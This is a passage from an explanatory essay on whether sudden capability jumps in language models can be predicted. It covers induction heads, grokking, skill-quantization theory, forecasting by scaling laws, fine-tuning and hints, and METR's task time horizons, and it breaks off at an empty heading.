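An all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain an abrupt change in the loss itself during the training of a single model. Researchers have found several such changes. The best known happens early in the training of nearly every transformer, and in 2022 researchers at Anthropic linked it to a simple circuit for copying.

### Induction heads

A transformer contains many attention heads, components that set how much information each token takes from each earlier token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a circuit of two heads in different layers. The first head gives each token a record of the token before it. The second, called the induction head, uses these records to find the token that followed the current one earlier in the text, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

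Suppose a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, a name split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" comes up again, the circuit finds the token that followed it the first time, "leys", and makes the model more likely to predict it. The circuit also does this with sequences of random tokens, so it can't be a memorised list of phrases. It can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and a model with the circuit is worse at predicting that first "Potter" than it was before the circuit formed.

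Olsson and colleagues measured how much models gain from context by comparing their loss on the 50th token of a text with their loss on the 500th. Early in training, the later token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to make a visible bump in the overall loss curve, where the loss briefly fell faster than just before or after. Learning arithmetic would change the loss far too little to be visible on that curve.

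In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the gain from context. One-layer models normally never form the circuit, which needs two layers. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models also showed the sudden gain. The evidence for large models is only correlational, and some of those models had just 15 checkpoints. Something else that happened at the same time, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could have produced both the heads and the gain.

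This ability appeared suddenly, but in roughly the same window for models of very different sizes. Anyone who had seen the jump in small models could therefore have predicted it in the next model.

### Grokking and the progress beneath it

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network trained on half of the possible equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late jump in accuracy grokking.

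In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a similar network on addition modulo 113 and found that it had learned to add by rotation. On a clock face with 113 hours, you can add 100 and 20 by turning the hand 100 places and then 20 more, which takes it past the top and on to 7. The network used five of these clocks at once, each turning at a different rate, and combined them so that only the right answer got a high score from all five.

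Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five rates, they could measure how well the network did at any point in training using only those rates, or using everything else. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, although its loss on new sums hardly moved. It then discarded the memorised answers, and its loss on new sums suddenly fell.

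The network discarded the memorised answers because of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the parameters and so favours solutions that work with small ones. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes a 2023 explanation along these lines, in which a general method needs smaller parameters than memorising once the training set passes a critical size. This makes sense because a memorised table, unlike a general method, has to grow with every new example.

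An observer with these measures could have seen at pass 5,000 that an ability was developing. But Nanda and colleagues derived the measures from the finished network, and they write that they still had no way to predict when the leap would come. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, describes a related difficulty: people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until somebody has solved it.

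The timing of grokking is also very sensitive to the set-up. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, cutting the training data by 1% raised the median time to grokking by 40% to 50%, so five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that grokking occurs only when settings such as weight decay are within a narrow range. With plenty of data, the long delay disappears, but the learning can still be abrupt. Nanda and colleagues found that, in this case, the loss fell sharply on the training sums and on new sums at the same time.

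### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer an explanation for why overall loss falls smoothly even if models learn some things in jumps. They suppose that knowledge comes in pieces, each a fact or skill that a model either has or lacks, and that models first learn the pieces that are useful most often because those reduce the loss most.

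Suppose that predicting each token takes exactly one skill, and that a model without the skill has a loss 2 bits higher on that token. The frequencies below are invented.

| Skill, in the order learned | Tokens that need it, out of 60 | Extra loss per token after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 2.00 bits |
| Spelling common words | 30 | 1.00 bits |
| Closing brackets and quotation marks | 10 | 0.67 bits |
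| Continuing numbered lists | 5 | 0.50 bits |
| Adding small numbers | 3 | 0.40 bits |

The other 12 tokens need rarer skills. In this example, a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of tokens needs the k-th skill, and the average extra loss is 2/(n + 1) bits once the model has learned n skills. That is 0.2 bits after 9 skills and 0.02 after 99. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.0002 bits, although the loss drops by 2 bits all at once on the tokens that need it.

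More generally, if the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the excess loss after n skills follows a power law, roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same power law as the model grows. The example has α = 1, but real curves are much flatter. For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured α at 0.083, so a model ten times as large has a loss about 17% lower.

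Michaud and colleagues propose that forecasters could also use this theory to predict when a model will acquire a future skill, by estimating how often that skill would help to predict the training text. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, the model in the table will learn to continue numbered lists after 12,000 tokens and will learn the hundredth skill after about 10 million.

They tested the theory on an artificial set of 500 tasks, some much more common than others. In each task, a network had to determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each task rather suddenly, generally learning the more common tasks first, while the total loss followed a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work on data designed to fit the theory.

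The evidence from real text is weaker. For most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but the same pattern would appear if skills were not discrete. They also sorted 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model into groups that each seemed to rely on one skill, such as counting upward. The theory predicts that the sizes of these groups fall off with an exponent of −1.08, and the measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. The 2025 paper *Physics of Skill Learning* reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls during training.

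How often a skill appears in the training data would also be a poor guide to when a model learns it if some skills depend on others. A model may train on many examples of long multiplication and learn nothing from them until it can add.

### One average, two groups

In experiments on long addition, exam questions and grammar, Zhao and colleagues found that some random starts led to an ability and others did not. This contradicts the theory, under which the same amount of training always produces the same skills.

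In the grammar experiment, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network can get this example right by moving the main auxiliary verb or by moving the first one. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question, "Will the dog that can swim bark?", but moving the first gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and the test used sentences on which the rules differ.

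Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each size. Most three-layer networks scored around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 56 of the six-layer networks had scored 100% and the other 24 had scored 0%, their average would also have been 70%. A graph of averages would then show no improvement from three layers to six, even though most of the six-layer networks had mastered the grammar.

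The amount of relevant training data had a similar effect in the exam experiment. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, nearly all the runs failed to learn the answer format. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all learned the format. The overall training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth group, even though their exam results were split. A developer could therefore forecast the training loss correctly and still not know which group a run would fall into.

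### Abilities that depend on where a model looks

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when in training an ability appears and what changes inside the model at that point. The study used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs from different random starts, with checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000 steps of training.

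Baherwani and colleagues tested four simple abilities: repeating a sequence of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something. For example, to show the last ability, a model should continue "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They counted an ability as present once the model gave the right next token the highest probability.

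In runs that learned to repeat a sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low until one checkpoint and was much higher at the next. Models of the same size learned this at very different points in different training runs, and in some runs the smaller models never learned it. All ten runs learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

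To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the ability with the one just before it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded how much each attention head in the later checkpoint drew on each earlier token. They then reran the earlier checkpoint with one head's attention pattern replaced by the later version, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. After repeating this for every head, they replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together. This was enough to bring out the ability in the earlier checkpoint, and it closed most of the gap between the two. In the repetition task, one of these heads had learned to draw on the previous token and another on the token to be copied, as in an induction circuit.

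The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of the processing the task required, and its main problem was where it took information from. This is good evidence about the cause but not a forecast, because the replacement patterns come from a later checkpoint of the same run. Each test also used only one prompt. Different prompts for the same task began to work at different times, and their sets of 16 heads overlapped only partly, though about five times as much as random sets would.

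The jumps in the Pythia models may also be less abrupt than they look. A model trains on about 2 billion tokens between two checkpoints, so it could be learning gradually in that time. A graph of probability can also exaggerate a jump. If the probability of the right token rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, then to 1% and then to 10%, the first increases are barely visible on the graph, even though each increase lowers the loss on that token by the same 3.3 bits.

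Baherwani and colleagues have firmer evidence from artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern. In one task, a network was given 16 bits and had to predict 16 more, each of which depended on three of the first 16. The loss on individual output bits stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. Just before one drop that they examined, two attention heads had settled on the right three positions. When they nudged every head toward the right positions from the start, the network learned the task almost immediately.

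The number of possible patterns helps explain the plateau. There are 560 ways to choose 3 positions out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8 out of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. Patterns that covered about half the positions were the hardest to learn, and with 32 bits the networks learned little beyond the simplest patterns in 10,000 steps. More attention heads helped, perhaps because each one is another chance to find the right pattern. This could also be why larger models learn sooner and more reliably.

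### Forecasting a probability instead of a date

Knowing which abilities models learn suddenly would help forecasters, but the existing explanations conflict. Baherwani and colleagues attribute sudden learning to the difficulty of linking the right tokens across a text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which followed a single model through training, suggests nearly the opposite. That model suddenly learned distinctions that depend on a single word, but gradually learned syntax and meanings spread over several words.

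Monitoring a training run closely may give some warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method for predicting when an ability will appear in a particular run, with a range of uncertainty. In a blind test on ten new runs, using a wider network than any before, the ability appeared within the predicted range every time. The method also raised no false alarms in 18 runs that the researchers had altered so that the ability could never appear. These results are good, but the samples are small. A method whose ranges were right only 74% of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 20 tries. Forecasters must also choose the ability beforehand.

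Before a training run begins, forecasters may only be able to give a probability that the model will acquire an ability of this kind, and estimating even that takes many runs. If 7 out of 10 runs acquire an ability, the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%. The rate also changes with model size, so ten small runs are weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

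A frontier model learns thousands of skills in one training run, which makes some forecasts easier. Suppose the next model could learn 1,000 skills and has an even chance of learning each one. If the chances are independent, it will almost certainly learn between 450 and 550 of them, so its average score across many tasks will be easy to predict. But nobody could predict whether it will learn a particular skill, and it has only a 3% chance of being able to do a task that needs five of them. If most of the 1,000 skills depend on one basic skill, a model that doesn't learn it could fail to learn nearly all the others, and even the total would be hard to forecast.

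## Can developers predict a larger model's abilities from smaller ones?

To predict a planned model's score on a test, developers usually train a series of small models by the same recipe. They fit one curve that predicts loss from training computation and another that predicts test score from loss. They then use the first curve to estimate the planned model's loss and the second to convert that estimate into a score.

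Suppose three small models have losses of 2.45, 2.20 and 2.03, each trained with ten times the computation of the one before. If loss cannot fall below 1.7, each tenfold increase removes a third of the loss above that limit, so the next model should have a loss of 1.92. If the three models also score 10%, 30% and 51% on a test, an S-shaped curve through those points gives about 66% at a loss of 1.92. But if all three had scored 1%, many different curves would fit equally well, some rising at the next model and others only at much larger models.

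The Delphi models, an open series from a project called Marin, show both the strength and the weakness of this procedure. According to marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the information page for one of the models, the team published a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2%, although it was based on models trained with 300 times less computation. Test scores were harder to forecast, because models trained with less than about 10²¹ arithmetic operations stay near chance. The team therefore forecast a smoother measure first, such as the probability of the right answer, and converted it into accuracy with a curve fitted to other organisations' models. The leading developer can't fit such a curve for an ability that no model has yet shown.

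### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a forecast of its scores on HumanEval, the test of writing short functions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that the forecast relied on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI fitted the formula

−E[ log(pass rate) ] = α · C^(−k)

where C is the training computation, the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, E is the average over problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left side is 0 for a model that always succeeds. Suppose it is 4 for the smallest model and halves with each tenfold increase in computation. After three such increases it is 0.5. If all the problems are equally hard, the pass rate has risen from 1.8% to 61%.

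The formula doesn't work for a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. This is good evidence that developers can extend a trend a long way once small models solve a problem occasionally. It provides little evidence about new abilities, which would appear first on problems like the 15 that OpenAI set aside.

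The same report describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was worth making, even when the result was unlucky. Among smaller models, the larger ones had done worse on this task, but GPT-4 did much better, so anyone who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a decline.

### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

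In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a difficulty specific to multiple-choice tests to the wrong answers. A model scores a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability, so a larger model can lose a point while its loss improves, as in this table of invented figures.

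| Option | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 28% | 40% |
| B | 24% | 50% |
| C | 24% | 5% |
| D | 24% | 5% |

The larger model's loss on the right answer is 1.32 bits, down from 1.84. But the larger model also assigns a higher probability to B, perhaps because it has learned a popular misconception, so the score on the question drops from 1 to 0. Even a perfect forecast of the probability of A could therefore give the wrong score.

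Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the result on each question followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. When they compared the right answer only with the other listed options, the share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the share further.

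The Brier score did not restore the correlation, even though Schaeffer's 2023 paper had used that score to make apparent jumps in ability disappear. A measure can therefore be smooth and still be hard to predict.

Averaging over many questions does not fully solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was competing with the right answer, so there is no particular reason for these effects to cancel out across questions. A precise forecast would need a separate curve for every wrong option in every question. Such curves might be possible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

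### How often does a simple curve fit?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often scores follow loss in a simple way. They re-examined published results on 46 tasks and called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. An example is

y = a · exp(c · x) + b

where x is the model's loss on a separate body of text, y is its score, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear line, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

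The 39% figure depends on what counts as a simple curve. A task whose scores follow an S-shaped curve fails the test, although a forecaster with results from models on both sides of the bend could fit that curve well. Forecasters with results from only the flat part would find the curve much harder to predict.

Small differences in method also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of experiments that shared ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one set and followed a clean curve in the other, which offered a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, one set of experiments showed no trend because its models' losses were too close together. On a test of questions about short passages, which training data looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on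 computer code.

Some of this irregularity therefore comes from measurement, and better methods could reduce it. Lourie and colleagues say their result is about current practice, and they point out that training neural networks was once notoriously difficult but later became routine.

*Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 paper on which Lourie also worked, reports one such improvement for the first step, from computation to loss. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, models of 4 to 34 million parameters showed no scaling law. With 256, they showed an accurate one, which the researchers tested on models of up to 268 million parameters. Even then, small errors in the fitted curve grew as the researchers extended it to larger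 models.

### Bringing an ability forward with fine-tuning

Better measurement of small models doesn't help if they all score at chance and their scores don't indicate when that will change. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers could use models that cannot yet do a task to predict when a better model will be able to.

Fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples there are, the weaker the model can be. Suppose models fine-tuned on 6,400 examples start to improve once their pretraining loss is below 2.1. With 1,600 examples they need a loss below 2.0, and with 400 examples below 1.9. Each time the number of examples falls to a quarter, the threshold falls by 0.1. Three more steps give a threshold of about 1.6 with six examples, which are few enough to put in a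 prompt. A model with no fine-tuning should therefore start to show the ability at about that loss.

Snell and colleagues described the scores with a line that is flat and then bends upward:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score from random guessing, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at the bend. They fitted a second formula for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, then extended it to the small number that fit in a prompt.

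The researchers tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They forecast each threshold using only intermediate checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold.

The method cannot predict very far ahead. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could predict the bend from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, and on the other two benchmarks from models trained with about half. OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4 covered a 1,000-fold increase in computation, but only for problems that small models could already solve sometimes.

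Snell and colleagues also made a forecast closer to the state of the art at the time, for a difficult programming test called APPS. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of it; the largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. The method predicted that the ability would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion, but the researchers had no larger model of the same kind to check this. The predicted threshold was about 0.15 nats below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss. By the same conversion from loss to size, an error of 0.1 nats, small enough to count as a success in the earlier tests, would make the predicted size wrong by a factor of two or three.

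It is also unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has in some form, or help the model learn a new one faster. Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

### Measuring small models with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier rather than changing the model. They gave small models hints and extrapolated from the results to predict a larger model's score without hints.

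The researchers tried three kinds of hint. Truncation puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt, and masking puts in the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. In both cases, they removed the final answer so that the model could not copy it. In logit mixing, the third kind, a stronger model (the teacher) helps choose each token. Both models score every possible token, and the program multiplies the teacher's scores by the hint level and adds them to the small model's. At a hint level of 0 the small model works alone, and at a high level the output is almost exactly what the teacher would write.

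Suppose a model is asked how many apples Ann has left if she picks 12, gives away a third of them and eats 2. A truncated hint might be that Ann gives away 4 and has 8 before eating any. A model that could not have planned this solution may still be able to subtract 2 from 8. Its success on the easier problem would show that ability, which a score of zero on the full problem would have hidden.

In the Delphi series, models trained with less than 10²² operations scored close to zero on GSM8K. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly as more words were shown, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones.

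More help also had much the same effect as more computation, so one formula could cover both:

score = max( F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−z)) ), with z = β₁c + β₂h + β₃

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation, so it goes up by 1 when the computation goes up tenfold, and h is the hint level. The fraction rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as z increases. B and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and F is the score of a model that cannot do the task. The constants β₁ and β₂ measure how much computation and hints help, and β₃ sets where the rise begins.

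As an invented example, suppose the limits are 0 and 1 and z = 2(c − 23) + 8h − 1. Adding a quarter of the solution then raises z by 2, as much as a tenfold increase in computation does.

| Training computation | No hint | Half the solution | Three quarters | All but the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ operations | 0.01% | 0.7% | 5% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ operations | 0.09% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 10²³ operations | 27% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

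A developer with only the two smaller models would see two scores near zero if neither model got hints. With hints, each row shows how quickly help raises the score, and comparing the rows shows how much help a tenfold increase in computation replaces. The developer can use these measurements to work out all three constants, then set c to 23 and h to 0 to get the 27% forecast for the large model before training it.

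In the real experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and used it to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The larger model scored 25.9%, within 3 percentage points of the forecast. A standard curve fitted to the same small models without hints predicted a score 13 points too low. Its prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations.

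This forecast used logit mixing, with a teacher that had the worked solution in its prompt. The other two kinds of hint, masking and truncation, gave less accurate forecasts when extrapolating that far. Masking predicted scores well below the true ones and truncation predicted scores well above them, although the average of the two was fairly accurate.

The researchers also tested the average of masking and truncation on four families of post-trained models, using AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Across these families and Delphi, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In 17 of 19 comparisons, the hint-based forecast for a family's largest model was more accurate than the standard forecast.

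Part of that improvement comes from how badly the standard method does when small models score near zero. In one case, the standard method used two small Qwen2.5 models to predict that the largest would score nearly 100%, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. A median error of 4.3 points is still good, but half of the errors were larger.

### What a hinted forecast needs

A hinted forecast assumes that the developer will train the large model in the same way as the small ones. Of the five families in the experiments, only Delphi is explicitly a series built to one recipe, so the best result comes from one series and one benchmark. The forecasts were also retrospective, because the large models already existed. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the formula after examining scores across each whole family, including the largest models. They left those models out when fitting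 the constants, but a forecast published before a training run would be a stricter test.

Chance differences between training runs also affect these predictions. For most of the smaller Delphi sizes, the researchers trained three models from different random starts and averaged their scores. Using logit mixing with only one model at each size raised the average error from 3.3 points to 10.2. Developers therefore have to pay for repeated runs, but only of the small, cheap models.

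The most serious restriction is that a person or model must already be able to solve the problems. Truncation and masking require worked solutions, and logit mixing requires a stronger model that has either learned the task or been shown the solution. For Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers kept only questions for which a frontier model could produce a correct solution, and after other exclusions used 176 of the 2,500. The method can therefore predict when a new model will reach an ability that people or other models already have, but it cannot be applied to problems that nobody has solved, because there is no solution from which to make a hint. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to find tests that have readable, verified solutions and that the best models have not mastered.

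### Other sources of information

Some methods, including hints, measure models along a second dimension besides computation. Snell and colleagues used the number of fine-tuning examples. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, used the amount of text in the prompt, most of it worked examples of other problems. Their formula, fitted to Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, predicted the 70-billion-parameter model's scores to within about 3 points on three kinds of task. But its prediction for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from another family, was off by 26 points on common-sense questions.

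Developers can also examine a model's next-token predictions as it reads an expert's solution, without asking it to write its own. Patel, Reddy and colleagues did this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), recording, for example, how often each model's first choice for the next token matched the expert's. Combinations of these measurements predicted how 18 reasoning models would rank on hard tests with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Similar measurements taken early in a training run roughly halved the error in forecasts of scores after up to 18 times as much computation. These results support the idea that averaging loss over text mostly unrelated to the task obscures useful information.

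Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network. They trained it on 9,504 records of how a language model's score on one task changed during training. After the first 20% of a new run, the network forecast scores for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 points across 66 tasks. S-shaped curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues supplied them with the model's true future loss. The network also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of later scores, and these contained 77.6%. A developer could use such a forecast to stop a run early, but can make it only after the run has begun.

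Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining computation after good post-training. They collected results from thousands of models and, for each level of computation, estimated the score that only the best 2% exceeded. This limit, fitted to older models, held well for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but on difficult mathematics problems newer models kept exceeding it at the same level of pretraining computation. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could move the limit on any benchmark. Forecasts based on pretraining computation alone are therefore least reliable where other parts of the method are improving, as with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

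### Predicting a score and foreseeing an ability

All these methods begin with a test for which somebody has chosen the questions and decided how to score the answers. Developers then forecast how well a future model will do on that test. These forecasts are useful for abilities that people already know they want or fear.

For example, a safety team may want to know when models will be able to break into a simulated computer network. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt by a frontier model at one such evaluation, from the UK's AI Security Institute, costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt as a hint and letting a weaker model finish it. If this works, developers could get some warning from models that would fail the whole task, though van Adrichem and colleagues did not include any safety evaluations in their experiments.

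Such a forecast would not have revealed GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which people seem to have noticed only after training. To forecast that ability, a researcher would have had to think of it and write a test for it. Thinking of an ability before the model exists is difficult, but the test is then easy to write, and even weak models might show traces of the ability.

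Loss covers every kind of text, including text that involves abilities nobody has named, but it does not identify those abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with about the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. A developer could therefore correctly predict that two planned models will have about the same abilities without knowing what those abilities will be.

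A score also depends on how people use the model. Asking large models for a chain of thought raised their scores on many problems, so a forecast that assumed direct answers would have been too low, even for a familiar test.

For some tests with known solutions, developers can now usefully forecast a larger model's performance from smaller models that score almost nothing on their own. They can repeat this for as many tests as they can write, but they have no comparable method for finding abilities their tests don't cover. Therefore, the premise that no known method turns a forecast of loss into a dependable list of abilities with dates should be narrowed.

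## Has measured AI progress jumped, or only sped up?

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the scores of systems that developers have already released, rather than from small models. If the best systems have improved steadily for years, a line through their scores may predict the next system's score. A jump would defeat this method because forecasters could not predict it from the earlier scores. A change of speed does less harm because forecasters can see it after a few releases and redraw the line.

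### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts is a research group that has looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now raises it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if the new point clearly departs from an established trend. The robustness test is needed because a surprising point means little when the earlier data are sparse or noisy.

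Now suppose the record instead starts to rise by 4 units a year. Each year then brings two years of progress at the old rate. No single year stands out, but after a decade the record is ten years ahead of the old trend. This is a change of rate, and AI Impacts starts a new trend line when two surprising points in a row suggest such a change.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that produced a robust jump in some measure, equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that produced smaller or less robust jumps. These counts show that large jumps happen, but not how often, because the researchers looked for likely cases.

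The definition also requires an earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside measures that go from zero to something, such as the number of scooters of a new brand, because any progress from zero would count as infinitely many years of progress. So the definition excludes abilities that no earlier model had at all, though these are what worry people most about emergence. To look for jumps in AI, researchers need a measure on which weak and strong models both score above zero.

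### How to measure a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which uses tasks that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and sets each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

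METR next fits a curve for each model that relates its success rate to the human time. In METR (2026), a note on the modelling assumptions, the formula amounts to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and h and β are constants fitted to its results. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

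A model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.5 would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 1-hour tasks, 50% of 4-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would therefore be 15 minutes, a sixteenth of its 50% horizon.

A 4-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

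### Seven months, then about four

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year.

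Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used 228 tasks instead of 170, found 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold.

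We can't treat these figures as a steady series, because they cover different periods and different tasks. January's figure of 89 days is shorter than November's 3.6 months (about 110 days). But all the recent figures are well below seven months, which suggests that the rate changed around 2024.

In the middle of this period, progress appeared to be speeding up rather than jumping. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but neither had caused a very large jump.

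### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

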